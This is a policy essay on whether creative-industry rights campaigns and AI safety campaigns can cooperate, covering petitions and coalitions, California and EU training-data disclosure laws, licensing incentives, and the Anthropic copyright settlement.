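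More than 800 people signed the call for a ban early on, according to Engadget's *Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and 800 others want a ban*, but neither Sam Altman nor anyone else notable from OpenAI did. Combs (2026), in *'Protect what's human'*, lists Joseph Gordon-Levitt alongside Prince Harry, the entrepreneur Richard Branson and the conservative activist Steve Bannon. Artists such as Stephen Fry and Kate Bush signed for themselves and did not commit any union, guild or studio.

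People this different could agree because the text is so short. It contains nothing about copyright, jobs or deepfakes, and it leaves open who would enforce the ban and how anyone would measure scientific consensus. A famous actor also risked little by signing, since hundreds of other people would share any criticism.

Three months after signing FLI's statement, Gordon-Levitt testified for Utah's HB 286. In February 2026 he joined members of Congress from both parties in Washington to speak about repealing Section 230, which shields social media companies from responsibility for what their users post. Neither measure would ban superintelligence, however, and he had backed SB 1047 a year before the statement was published. His interest in AI regulation therefore seems to have led him to sign, rather than the other way around.

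The statement has most clearly influenced later statements. FLI's next declaration repeats the demand almost word for word, and Team Human, a campaign fronted by YouTubers, links to it.

### The Creators Coalition on AI

The Creators Coalition on AI is better evidence of what creators ask for when they write the text themselves. Daniel Kwan, co-director of *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, had the idea with his producing partner, Jonathan Wang. They had been planning the group for months when Disney announced a deal with OpenAI that, in Kwan's words, "completely blindsided" Hollywood. The founders then moved the launch up to December 2025, according to FutureParty. PetaPixel's *Creators Coalition Will Face Down the Threat From Generative AI* (2026) counts 18 founders and more than 500 initial signatories. The Decoder's *Oscar winners and Hollywood A-listers launch coalition to set AI rules*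 lists Cate Blanchett, Natalie Portman and Paul McCartney among the supporters.

The founders set four priorities:

- transparency, consent and payment for the use of creative work and data
- protection for jobs, and planning for the change
- safeguards against misuse and deepfakes
- a continuing place for human authorship

None of the four is about losing human control of AI, so a creator who thinks catastrophic risk is hype could support them all.

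Movieguide's *Who's Leading the Charge of Hollywood Stars Fighting Back on AI?* describes one of the coalition's founders, Randima Fernando, as a co-founder and former executive director of the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that campaigns against the damage social media and AI do to society. He no longer runs the Center, so his involvement isn't evidence that it funds or directs the coalition. Four other founders work at the Berggruen Institute, a think tank in Los Angeles. The launch announcement names no funder, and Kwan says the people building the coalition volunteer their time.

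Kwan and Gordon-Levitt explained their plans in HitRecord's *The AI debate is fracturing the creator community*, a conversation recorded in January 2026. Kwan wants to unite everyone who makes things, from crew members to studios and YouTubers. Together they would build fair systems for using AI, and use lawsuits, legislation and public pressure against companies that ignore them. They would then help teachers, doctors and other professions do the same. The coalition had already brought leaders of the directors', writers', actors' and crew unions together for a meeting. Attending a meeting doesn't commit a union to anything, but it is more than FLI had asked of unions in its first statement.

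In the same conversation, Kwan said the real division was between people who want to move fast and break things and people who want to slow down and get this right. Gordon-Levitt interrupted to say that he usually bristles at the idea of slowing down. "We should go fast," he said, as long as somebody steers. He had signed the call to ban superintelligence three months earlier. His positions are compatible, because a person can want useful tools quickly and still oppose building superintelligence. But safety advocates can't assume that everyone who signed the statement wants AI development as a whole to slow down.

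Kwan's own opinions are closer to those of AI safety advocates. He said an arms race between companies and nations was pushing developers to release AI as fast as possible, and he hoped that people in many countries would press for global coordination. Pressing for global coordination isn't among the coalition's four priorities. Kwan also doesn't want the coalition to demand a complete ban on generative AI, because he said that would get its members "laughed out of the rooms" where people decide how to use the technology.

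The coalition also has to settle who gets paid for training data. Kwan asked how payments would reach cinematographers, costume designers and lighting crews, given that studios own most of his copyrights. Gordon-Levitt replied that people signed their contracts before this technology existed, and that there should probably be legislation. The coalition wants studios as members too, so it could spend years on this question before getting to frontier AI.

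The founders call the coalition an "agnostic convening organisation", according to downthetubes' *Creators Coalition on AI gathers steam*. That may explain why it has been slow to take legal or political action. No lawsuit, bill or lobbying by the coalition has come to light since its launch. In June 2026 Ted Tremper, one of the founders, gave the first of a planned series of quarterly updates, available as Sundance Collab's *Exploring AI with the Creators Coalition on AI (CCAI)* (2026).

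Kwan addressed catastrophic risk in a separate project, as a producer of the documentary *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, which went to the Sundance film festival in January 2026. Its trailer prominently features Jeffrey Ladish, an AI safety researcher who warns about superhuman AI, and had 5.8 million YouTube views by April, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Gordon-Levitt praised the film when he announced the coalition on HITRECORD, so the two projects share supporters as well as a producer. But the coalition did not add the danger of superhuman AI to its four priorities, and we can't tell from the view count whether anyone contacted a politician after watching.

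### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

SAG-AFTRA went further than any individual actor by signing the Pro-Human AI Declaration as an organisation. Faith groups, unions, conservative and progressive organisations and AI researchers worked on the text in several workshops and ratified it in New Orleans in January 2026. FLI wrote the preamble and announced the declaration on 4 March. The other backers include the American Federation of Teachers, the consumer group Public Citizen and the conservative Institute for Family Studies (Hardin, 2026, *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition*).

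Many of the 33 principles in *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) would suit the strictest AI safety advocates. The declaration repeats the demand for a ban on superintelligence and also calls for off-switches on powerful systems. It rules out designs that let a system copy itself, improve itself without human help or resist shutdown. An independent body would have to review a highly autonomous system before development began if people couldn't be sure of controlling it. By contrast, SB 1047, the last frontier AI bill the union supported, would not have banned any type of AI outright.

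On paper, then, SAG-AFTRA has endorsed a tougher policy than any it had lobbied for, but the wording makes that easy to do. In the version of Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) that bears the dates of the New Orleans meeting, signatories only "agree with the spirit" of the principles. A union could sign it and, without breaking any promise, later oppose a bill that put the superintelligence clause into law. The declaration's website lists 313 organisations and more than 900 people, and one of the first names is Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI developer DeepMind. If he and the activists who want to stop such companies can both sign, the text doesn't commit either of them to much.

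Creators receive little in return. The preamble warns of "humans replaced as creators, counselors, caregivers and companions", but none of the 33 principles concerns copyright, licensing or digital replicas. The closest is a right to have personal data deleted from training sets, which might help an actor whose face or voice counts as personal data but would be hard to apply to a novel. Developers' liability would cover defects, false claims about what their systems can do and poor safety controls, but not copying books.

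On the day of the launch, the Tech Institute of the AFL-CIO union federation issued a supplement supporting the spirit of the declaration and listing eight further policies, including one to "support and promote copyright and intellectual property protections". Of all these efforts, the supplement comes closest to combining both movements' demands. But the institute endorsed only the declaration's general headings, such as "Keeping Humans in Charge", and did not repeat the superintelligence clause. The other signatories didn't adopt the supplement, so an AI safety researcher who signed the declaration has made no promise about copyright.

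SAG-AFTRA's signature is modest evidence that it could be a lasting ally, because the union accepted the safety advocates' most ambitious demand without getting a clause of its own. Its public work since then has been for its own legislation. Later in March it welcomed a White House framework for a single national AI policy, according to Fox News' *Hollywood union praises Trump's AI policy as 'protections for human creativity'*. In June its members signed an open letter urging Congress to pass the NO FAKES Act, according to Fuster (2026), *SAG-AFTRA's Anti-Deepfake Bill Endorsement Draws 16,000 Signatures*. It is unclear whether the union has asked any legislator to act on the superintelligence clause.

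FLI, by contrast, has spent money on advertising. In February 2026 it launched Protect What's Human, a campaign with a budget of up to $8 million, which Hardin says was running in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. In one advertisement that Combs describes, a narrator asks whether the next generation will value its creativity "now that anything can be imagined by an app". Another praises the hands that built America. Creators and other workers could share these themes, but the campaign's closing request is only to regulate AI, which commits viewers to no particular law.

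### Creators recruited for their audiences

The actors in SAG-AFTRA organised to protect their pay and likenesses, and safety advocates approached them afterwards. Other creators became involved in AI safety because they have audiences. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that safety groups have sponsored social media posts, worked with the author and YouTube star Hank Green, and run an eight-week fellowship for experienced creators. Transformer's *Plz Don't Kill Us* describes a month-long bootcamp in Berkeley partly funded by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest organisations concerned with human extinction from AI. Nearly 60 creators lived there rent-free on the condition that they posted a video of at least 15 seconds every day, and anyone who missed the deadline had to leave.

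That is the strictest obligation in any of these efforts, and it doesn't concern policy. A video could be about anything, as long as it wasn't needlessly cruel or carelessly misinformed.

Team Human, which began on 3 October 2026, is much larger. Mario Joos, Oliver Gilpin and Drew Spartz founded it, and the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, supports it. More than 60 well-known creators lead the campaign, according to CAIS's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. The campaign advertises their combined audience of over 300 million subscribers. As Diario TI cautions, that total is not a count of separate people, and subscribers haven't signed anything just because a YouTuber they follow has. Mark Rober, an engineer and entertainer, accounts for more than a quarter of the total, with 83.1 million subscribers.

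The creators ask for a worldwide slowdown through international agreements. Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI* proposes that governments track the specialised chips used to build frontier AI and restrict how and when developers build new systems. It also calls for an international watchdog like the one that checks nuclear programmes. It mentions artists who have to "compete with copies of themselves", but the campaign seeks no licence fees, copyright enforcement or likeness rights.

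The video makers it quotes don't give copyright as their reason for joining either. Joseph's Machines, a channel with 7.7 million subscribers, cites the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face and fear of what more powerful systems might do. Lindsay Nikole signed to protect the environment and worries about critical thinking and creativity, while Jenny Hoyos wants to fight misinformation. Only Joseph's Machines gives a reason related to losing control of AI, so Nikole and Hoyos might be content with measures that did nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

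A member of the public can join by entering a name, an email address and a postal code. Video makers commit more, because a video about AI policy takes time to produce and may earn less than their usual material. They also depend on Google for much of their audience, but the demand is less provocative than it once would have been, because the head of Google DeepMind is among the AI executives who called for a slowdown in September. Team Human says it paid no creator to join, but acknowledges that CAIS separately sponsors videos about AI safety, which the makers have to label. A YouTuber can accept that money and be sincere, but the strength of the alliance depends partly on who keeps making such videos after the sponsorship ends.

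For safety advocates, these creators have a clear advantage over rights holders because no licensing deal can buy off their campaign. But they have no union or guild to keep working on the issue when their viewers tire of it. CAIS has promised to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels in autumn 2026, and whether it does will be an early sign of follow-through. No report of a delivery has appeared so far.

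The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) ran a songwriting contest with HiiiWAV, a creative technology incubator in Oakland. The prizes totaled $25,000, according to a CAIS press release. The judges, who included CAIS staff, gave $15,000 to Sasha Allen for "The Bluebirds", a folk song about what people and the environment lose when machines take over making art. A song by Maya Love Coppola about building something we can no longer control won the $3,000 third prize. The result suggests that CAIS is willing to promote creators' worries, even ahead of its own. But it didn't ask the winners to endorse any policy, and the contest gave musicians no new rights over their work.

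The same week, CAIS and a group called With Good Neighbors held an invitation-only retreat in Los Angeles for actors, digital creators, philanthropists and media executives. Shaina Zafar, who founded With Good Neighbors, said the guests were "committing capital and building infrastructure". CAIS's press release gives no sums, donors or shared demands. It was issued on 8 October, the last day of the retreat, so it is too early to look for results.

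### What the texts leave out

The table compares these statements with "Stealing Isn't Innovation", the Human Artistry Campaign's drive over training data. It omits the film, the contest and the retreat because they produced no joint list of demands.

| Text | Organiser | Who joined from the creative industries | Limits on the most dangerous AI | Copyright, licensing or consent to training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
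| Statement on Superintelligence (October 2025) | FLI | Individual artists | Ban until there is scientific consensus and public support | None |
| Creators Coalition on AI (December 2025) | 18 founders, mostly from film and television | Individuals; union leaders attended a meeting | None | Consent and payment |
| Stealing Isn't Innovation (January 2026) | Human Artistry Campaign | Individual artists, trade bodies and unions | None | Licensing, enforcement and a right to opt out |
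| Pro-Human AI Declaration (March 2026) | FLI with partner organisations | SAG-AFTRA | Ban on superintelligence, off-switches, independent review | None, apart from a right to delete personal data |
| Supplement to the declaration (March 2026) | AFL-CIO Tech Institute | None separately | General support for human control | Copyright protections |
| Team Human (October 2026) | Three founders, with support from CAIS | Online video creators | International slowdown, tracking of chips, a watchdog | None |

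The omissions probably help explain the long lists of names. A copyright clause in FLI's superintelligence statement might have put off signatories who think training on books is fair use, and a slowdown clause would have divided the Creators Coalition's own founders. Leaving out the other side's demand is a sensible way to collect signatures, but it makes it hard to tell whether a signatory would support that demand.

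The rights campaigners also have a bill to work on after the signing. Luke Hogg and Nick Garcia, who oppose the Human Artistry Campaign, write at Tech Policy Press that it has mostly lobbied for the NO FAKES Act. The campaign's supporters can therefore ask a senator to vote on an existing text. A YouTuber who wants an international treaty to slow down AI has no equivalent text, and it is much easier for a politician to welcome and then ignore a petition than a request for a vote.

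## Can one disclosure law serve copyright claims and safety oversight?

Copyright owners and safety overseers both want AI developers to open their records, but they mostly want different records. An author needs to know whether a developer copied her book and where it got the copy. A safety overseer needs to know which tests the developer ran, whether the finished model can help somebody make a pathogen, what has gone wrong since release, and how well the developer protects the weights from theft. One law can impose both kinds of duty in separate provisions, as the European Union's does. A single disclosure that gives both sides what they need is much harder to write.

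### Where the two needs meet

Copyright claims and safety oversight overlap most clearly on the question of where training data came from. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported finding child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a public collection of links to billions of images that Stability AI had used for its image generator. Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026), in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, point out that the public knows about such material only because outside researchers could inspect the dataset. Illustrators had already searched the same collection for their own pictures. Both groups could investigate the dataset once its name was known.

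Abuse material is a grave harm but not a catastrophic risk. Papers on making viruses more transmissible, for example, are a more relevant hazard in training data for safety advocates. They also have reason to look for test questions, because if a model was trained on a test's questions and answers, its score partly reflects memory. This problem is called benchmark contamination. The Center for AI and Digital Policy and the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI told a federal appeals court that undisclosed data can hide contamination as well as copyrighted or illegal material, according to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026).

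Rights holders and safety advocates would also both benefit if developers had to keep records and let somebody inspect them. An auditor could search a developer's stored data for a novel and for virology papers, and report the results without publishing any trade secrets. But SB 53, California's safety disclosure law, doesn't require audits. It protects some whistleblowers and prohibits some false statements, but both provisions concern catastrophic risk. An engineer who reported that colleagues were downloading pirated novels would need protection from another law.

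### AB 2013 and the "high-level summary"

In 2024, the head of the voice actors' association urged California's governor to sign AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026. The law covers generative AI systems released since 2022 that Californians can use. Their developers must post a summary of the training data that addresses the 12 topics listed in AGORA's *California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)*.

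Several of the topics are useful to copyright owners. A developer must give the sources or owners of its datasets, state whether they contain copyrighted material and whether it bought or licensed them, and say when it collected the data. Safety overseers learn less from the disclosures. The developer must say whether it cleaned or modified the data and why, so a company that had removed pathogen research might disclose that. But it doesn't have to say what dangerous material it left in, and none of the topics concerns what the model can do. The law also exempts military systems that only federal bodies can use, which are among those a safety overseer might most want to examine.

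How much anyone learns depends on the phrase "high-level summary". Crowell & Moring notes in *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025) that the law doesn't define it. Lawmakers chose that phrase over a stricter "description of each dataset". The law firm Ervin Cohen & Jessup asks whether a developer could list its sources without saying which dataset came from which, and thinks a single collective summary would arguably defeat the law's purpose. An illustrator who wonders whether xAI's Grok was trained on her drawings may get a source name and a date range to check, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). The law doesn't entitle her to a searchable list of works.

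AB 2013 also has no penalty of its own, so the state would have to enforce it through California's general unfair competition law, as Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* explains. OpenAI and Anthropic have posted disclosures, and so has xAI, even though it is suing to overturn the law. xAI's disclosure takes up about two pages of its Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, which describes its safety measures. Developers can therefore publish both kinds of information together at little expense. But AB 2013 doesn't provide for anyone to check that the disclosures are accurate.

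### xAI's challenge

xAI sued California's attorney general on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. It called AB 2013 a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), and argued that forcing it to publish the information violated its right to free speech. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. Reason's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) quotes his reasoning that the summaries are commercial speech, which governments may regulate more freely, because they help people decide which model to use. He found xAI's trade-secret claim too abstract. But he decided only that xAI was unlikely to win, and California has not promised to leave the company alone. xAI argued its appeal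 before the Ninth Circuit on 18 November 2026, and the court had not ruled ten days later.

The appeal brought creators and AI safety advocates together. Harrow and Rashkovich (2026), in *Brief of Amici Curiae Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology*, defend AB 2013 for a coalition that includes the National Association of Voice Actors, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and several groups that campaign on advanced AI, including Encode and the Secure AI Project. They compare the summaries to the ingredient list on a food packet. Beyond consumer protection, their main arguments concern public health, child safety and privacy.

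The safety groups supported a law that voice actors had wanted, nearly two years after the campaign for it ended. They also had their own reason to do so. SB 53 requires developers to publish information too, and a ruling that mandatory training-data summaries violate free speech could help a developer challenge it. Harrow and Rashkovich write that the court's reasoning will shape "the constitutional landscape for AI governance". The brief is good evidence that the two movements can work together on disclosure, but it doesn't show that either would make a sacrifice for the other.

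### AB 412 and the individual work

SAG-AFTRA sponsored a more specific bill, AB 412, with the voice actors and the Concept Art Association. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 412 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026) explains that the bill was meant to fill a gap in AB 2013: that law requires only summaries, so artists have to sue to find out whether a developer used a particular work, and many can't afford to.

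Under the 30 June 2026 version of the California Legislature's *Generative artificial intelligence* (2026), a copyright owner would prove her identity and send the developer her works' registration numbers. The developer would have 30 days to search its training datasets and other records, allowing for changes such as cropping or a different file format, and send her a list of the works it found. If it didn't answer, she could sue. Each day of delay would count as a separate violation, worth $1,000 or her actual losses, so an answer 60 days late could cost the developer $60,000. Before suing, she would have to give the developer 30 days' notice, and it could avoid the penalty by answering within that time.

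When SAG-AFTRA (2025) announced AB 412 in March 2025, it said the bill would give owners information about how developers obtained their work. The later version required only a list of works. The omission is serious because the source of a copy can decide a case. In the authors' suit against Anthropic, the court held that training was fair use but that downloading pirated books was not. Under the later version of AB 412, an author could have learned that her novel was in the training data but not whether the developer had bought or pirated it.

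BSA, the software industry's trade body, argued in *AB 412 Asks Every Company That Uses AI to Answer an Impossible Question* (2026) that developers couldn't comply. It said that a registration number leads to a title and an owner's name, not to a text that a company can search for. Companies also delete and rebuild datasets as they work, and some never kept the records. The first problem looks manageable, because the bill would have let a developer ask for other information it reasonably needed, though not for a copy of the work in a form suitable for training. The second is harder, because the bill covered only the records a developer "maintained" and required developers to keep only the requests themselves. A company that deleted its old training data would therefore have had less to search and disclose. Deleting the data would also have hurt safety auditors, who need it to find out why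 a model behaves as it does.

BSA also complained that the bill would cover a hospital or bank that had only adapted another company's model. SB 53's main duties fall on far fewer companies, so a law that combined both sets of duties would need two thresholds for which companies it covers.

AB 412 gave safety groups a chance to back a measure that mattered mainly to creators, but none of those named above as defenders of AB 2013 appears among its supporters in the Judiciary Committee's analysis. They may have lacked time, or may have thought a bill about individual works was outside their remit. The listed supporters are mostly creators' associations, unions and local Democratic groups, plus two technology watchdogs. The Electronic Frontier Foundation opposed the bill, and its representative, Alajaji (2026), cited the many pending lawsuits as proof that copyright holders are "neither powerless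 nor unprotected".

The Assembly passed the bill by 45 votes to 16 in May 2025, and its author then postponed it to 2026 (Mullin, 2025, *California A.B. 412 Stalls Out*). Two Senate committees approved it in June 2026, but a third held it back on 13 August (LegiScan, *CA AB412*). The two-year legislative session ended that month, so the sponsors will need a new bill.

### The TRAIN Act, the EU template and SB 53

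The TRAIN Act, a bill from Senators Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, and Peter Welch, a Democrat, would use subpoenas instead of a web form. A copyright owner would swear that she believed in good faith that a developer had trained on her work and that she wanted to protect her rights. She could then subpoena the training material that contained it. If the developer ignored the subpoena, courts would presume that it had copied the work unless it proved otherwise (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, *Blackburn, Welch Hold Roundtable with Over 20 Artists*, 2026). The developer could still argue that the copying was fair use.

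A copyright owner needs some basis for her belief before she can swear to it. An AB 2013 summary that names a dataset might provide one, so the two measures could work well together for authors. A safety regulator couldn't use the subpoena unless it owned a copyright.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, using a template the European Commission issued in July 2025. Developers name the large public datasets they used and describe their licensed, scraped, user and synthetic data. For scraped data, they list the top 10% of internet domains by the amount of content taken, with a lighter rule for small companies. They also describe how they respected owners' opt-outs and how they removed illegal content. The description of illegal content removal is slightly useful to both rights holders and safety advocates, but it doesn't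 cover papers on viruses, which are usually legal.

The Act deals with safety separately. Developers of the most capable models must assess serious risks and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office, and the accompanying code of practice has separate chapters on copyright and safety. The AI Office can also demand technical documents about how a developer obtained, selected and filtered its data. That power comes closest, among the provisions compared here, to a disclosure that would serve both movements, but authors have no right to see the documents.

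SB 53 does not require developers to summarize their training data. A large frontier developer must publish a safety plan and, before releasing a new model, summaries of its risk assessments and of any outside evaluators' role. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services incident reports and periodic summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. It may redact trade secrets and security details from what it publishes.

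| Measure | Information disclosed | Recipient | Deadline | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB 2013 (in force) | Summary of datasets on 12 topics | The public | Before release or a substantial modification | None of its own; general unfair-competition law |
| AB 412 (held in committee, August 2026) | Which of an owner's registered works the developer found in its data | The copyright owner | 30 days after a request | $1,000 a day or actual losses; none if the developer answers after notice |
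| TRAIN Act (proposed) | Training material containing the owner's works | The copyright owner | After a subpoena | Courts presume copying |
| EU template (in force) | Main datasets and domains; handling of opt-outs and illegal content | The public | When the model goes on sale; August 2027 for models sold before August 2025 | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| SB 53 (in force) | Safety plans, risk assessments, incidents | The public; a state office for incidents and internal risks | Before release; 15 days for incidents, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Up to $1 million per violation |

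### What an author and an auditor would learn about one model

Suppose a large developer trains a model on web pages, licensed news articles and a collection of pirated novels, including a thriller whose author has registered her copyright. The developer filters out most papers on making viruses more transmissible but misses some. Its tests then show that the model can guide a beginner through several steps of that process. The author wants to know whether the developer used her book, and an outside safety auditor the developer hasn't hired wants to know how dangerous the model is.

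The author would learn from the AB 2013 summary that the data includes copyrighted books and when the developer collected them. If the summary named the pirate library, she would have a strong clue. The auditor might read that the developer removed "harmful content" without learning how much was left.

Under AB 412, the author would have learned within 30 days whether her thriller was used in training, but not where the developer got the copy. Under the TRAIN Act, she could get the training material itself, and a file name alone might reveal that the copy was pirated. The auditor would get nothing under either bill.

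The EU summary would help the author if the pirate site were among the listed domains or datasets. The auditor would see a general account of how the developer removed illegal content, while the full risk assessment would go to officials. Under SB 53, the author would get nothing, and the auditor would get a summary of the pathogen tests, perhaps with important details blacked out.

Under any of these measures, the auditor would probably never learn about the virology papers that the filter missed. Their presence is arguably the most important fact about the training data for safety, and only the AI Office would have a clear power to ask about it. Authors could easily win the disclosure they campaign for without making that kind of fact public.

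### Do lawsuits teach developers to hide their data?

A developer that names its training data gives plaintiffs evidence. In February 2023, Meta's paper on its first Llama model listed Books3, a collection of pirated books, among the training data. In July, several authors sued Meta, relying on that admission. Eleven days later, Meta's paper on Llama 2 described the data only as a new mix from publicly available sources. Other developers could conclude that disclosing less is legally safer. But Meta had probably settled the wording before the authors sued, so it may reflect a general fear of lawsuits more than a reaction to this one.

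Developers have reasons for secrecy besides copyright lawsuits. OpenAI withheld details of GPT-4's training data in March 2023, citing competition and safety. xAI's complaint against AB 2013 is about competitors copying its methods. If those reasons are sincere, developers would hide much of their data even if no author sued.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an annual project led from Stanford University, is the best attempt to measure how much developers disclose. The 2025 edition scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, with one point for each item adequately disclosed. The indicators are grouped into the inputs used to build a model, the model itself and its use after release. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025, when IBM scored 95 and xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Harrow and Rashkovich quote the index's finding that the group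 that includes training data is "the least transparent yet most heterogeneous".

The number of copyright cases grew both between 2023 and 2024, when scores rose, and after 2024, when scores fell, so only the later change fits the theory that lawsuits cause secrecy. The 2025 edition also changed many of the questions and added xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek, so the 2024 and 2025 averages don't measure the same thing. The index records disclosures but not companies' reasons for making or withholding them, so it can't show cause. A better test would follow the same data questions for the same companies, and compare those that authors had sued with similar ones that they hadn't. Even that comparison could mislead, because authors tend to sue the companies that copied most, and those companies may have had more to hide from the start.

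Lawsuits are therefore a plausible cause of secrecy about books and images, but how much of it they cause is unknown. Safety advocates should worry most about companies destroying records, since an auditor can eventually get access to a secret dataset but not a deleted one. A law could reduce the conflict by requiring developers to keep their data and show it confidentially to a regulator. Authors would still want to know what the regulator found, and developers would resist that disclosure most.

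### What court discovery has exposed

Discovery, in which each side of a US lawsuit must hand over relevant evidence, including internal messages, has revealed far more about how developers obtained books than any published summary. In the Anthropic case, as the Judiciary Committee recounts, the court found that the company had downloaded more than seven million copies of books from pirate sites in 2021 and 2022. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written of avoiding a "legal/practice/business slog". In 2024 the company began buying millions of printed books, cutting off the bindings and scanning the pages. It kept some books that it never used for training.

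In a similar case against Meta, the evidence showed that the company had tried to license books from publishers and found it harder than expected. It then turned to pirate libraries, with the approval of its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Neither fact would fit naturally into any of the 12 topics in AB 2013. The authors who sued learned who had made the decision and what alternatives the company had considered. A safety regulator would want to know the same things about the release of a risky model.

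This weakens the claim that lawsuits only produce secrecy. Lawsuits may discourage companies from volunteering information, but they can also force companies to disclose information they would never have volunteered. Opponents of AB 412 recognised the value of such forced disclosure when they complained that the bill would create discovery before anyone had sued.

Discovery is still a poor substitute for safety oversight. A plaintiff can demand only what is relevant to her claim, so an author's lawyers would struggle to obtain the results of a pathogen test. Courts often keep sensitive documents confidential, and the process is slow. The court's findings about Anthropic's downloads came in 2025, three to four years after the downloads began, but a regulator may need to hear about a dangerous incident within a day. The parties can also end the process at any time by settling. Anthropic settled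 before trial, so no jury heard the evidence about how it got the books.

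## Do licensing deals and settlements end the interest in regulation?

Rights holders that have taken money from one AI company have mostly gone on suing others. Universal Music settled with the music generator Udio in October 2025 but was still suing Udio's rival Suno in September 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why some musicians aren't happy about labels signing AI deals with platforms* (2026). It is harder to tell whether payment makes rights holders less willing to support safety rules, because few of them had backed such rules before being paid. The form of payment probably matters, since a one-off payment for past copying gives the recipient no reason to care how the developer does afterwards.

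### Four ways to pay a rights holder

A settlement compensates rights holders for what a developer has already done. Once they have been paid in full, they neither gain nor lose from the developer's later success, but if the developer pays in instalments, they need it to stay solvent until the last payment.

A licensing deal with a fixed annual fee pays the same amount until the contract ends, however many people use the developer's models. The New York Times signed a deal of this kind with Amazon in 2025, which The Wall Street Journal put at $20 million to $25 million a year. A rule that slowed Amazon down would cost the newspaper nothing until renewal, when a developer that had stopped training new models might offer less for articles to train on.

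A usage-based royalty rises and falls with the developer's business. Suno passes part of its revenue to Warner Music and its other partner labels, and the labels decide what their artists get, according to ArtistDirect's *Suno Launches v6 AI Music Models with Licensed Catalogs* (2026).

Shares tie rights holders most closely to a developer's success, because the share price reflects everything investors expect the developer to earn. A warrant, the right to buy shares later at a price fixed now, magnifies the effect because it is worthless if the shares end up below that price. Disney's agreement with OpenAI, announced in December 2025, was entirely in warrants, with no cash licence fee, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026).

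### An invented example: Harbour Books and a two-year pause

Suppose a publisher, Harbour Books, has licensed its catalogue to a developer. A new law then forbids developers to train new models for two years but lets them keep selling the ones they have. The developer's revenue stays at $200 million a year. Without the pause, it would have reached $250 million in the first year and $350 million in the second. The developer's shares, worth $10 each when the law passes, fall to $7 instead of rising to $15.

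The table shows what Harbour would have received, or what its holding would be worth, at the end of the two years. The publisher, the developer and all the figures are invented.

| Form of payment | Without the pause | With the pause | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-off settlement of $10 million, already paid | $10 million | $10 million | None |
| Fixed fee of $5 million a year | $10 million | $10 million | None until renewal |
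| Royalty of 2% of revenue | $12 million | $8 million | $4 million |
| 1 million shares | $15 million | $7 million | $8 million |
| Warrants to buy 2 million shares at $10, expiring after two years | $10 million | Nothing | $10 million |

Other figures would change the size of the losses, but Harbour would still lose nothing under the settlement, and the warrants could still lose all their value. If Harbour cared only about money, it would be indifferent to the pause if it had settled and would lobby hard against it if it held warrants.

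A milder law that only required the developer to publish a safety plan and report incidents, as under California's SB 53, would barely change the developer's revenue or share price, so even warrants would give Harbour little reason to object. Payment should therefore weaken support for a pause far more than support for disclosure rules.

Which company pays also matters. Suno makes songs and isn't a frontier developer, so a pause that applied only to frontier models might leave Warner's royalties from Suno untouched. A rights holder with shares in OpenAI or Anthropic would have much more to lose from such a pause.

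### The Bartz v. Anthropic settlement

Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic in August 2024 for using their books to train its model Claude. The judge, William Alsup, ruled that the training was fair use but that Anthropic must face trial over books it had downloaded from pirate sites. He let the three authors represent other rights holders only on the piracy claim, as the Authors Guild explains. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion before the trial began.

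A second judge, Araceli Martínez-Olguín, gave the settlement final approval on 20 July 2026. It covers 482,460 books that Anthropic took from the pirate libraries Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). To qualify, a book needed a standard book number and a timely US copyright registration. By April 2026, owners had claimed payment for 440,490 of the books, or 91.3%. Only 350 owners opted out in time and in the proper form, for a total of 1,802 books.

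In return for the money, the owners gave up their claims over how Anthropic obtained and copied the listed books before 25 August 2025. They can still sue over text that Claude produces and over anything Anthropic has done since that date. Owners of books that aren't on the list gave up nothing. The agreement also doesn't permit Anthropic to train on the books in future (Infobae, *Anthropic inicia el pago de USD 1.500 millones a escritores tras demanda*, 2026).

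Anthropic must also destroy the pirated files and any copies made from them. According to the Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026), the company says it didn't train any of its commercially released language models on either collection, so destroying the files would not alter any model on sale. Neither the payment nor the destruction affects how Anthropic tests its models for danger.

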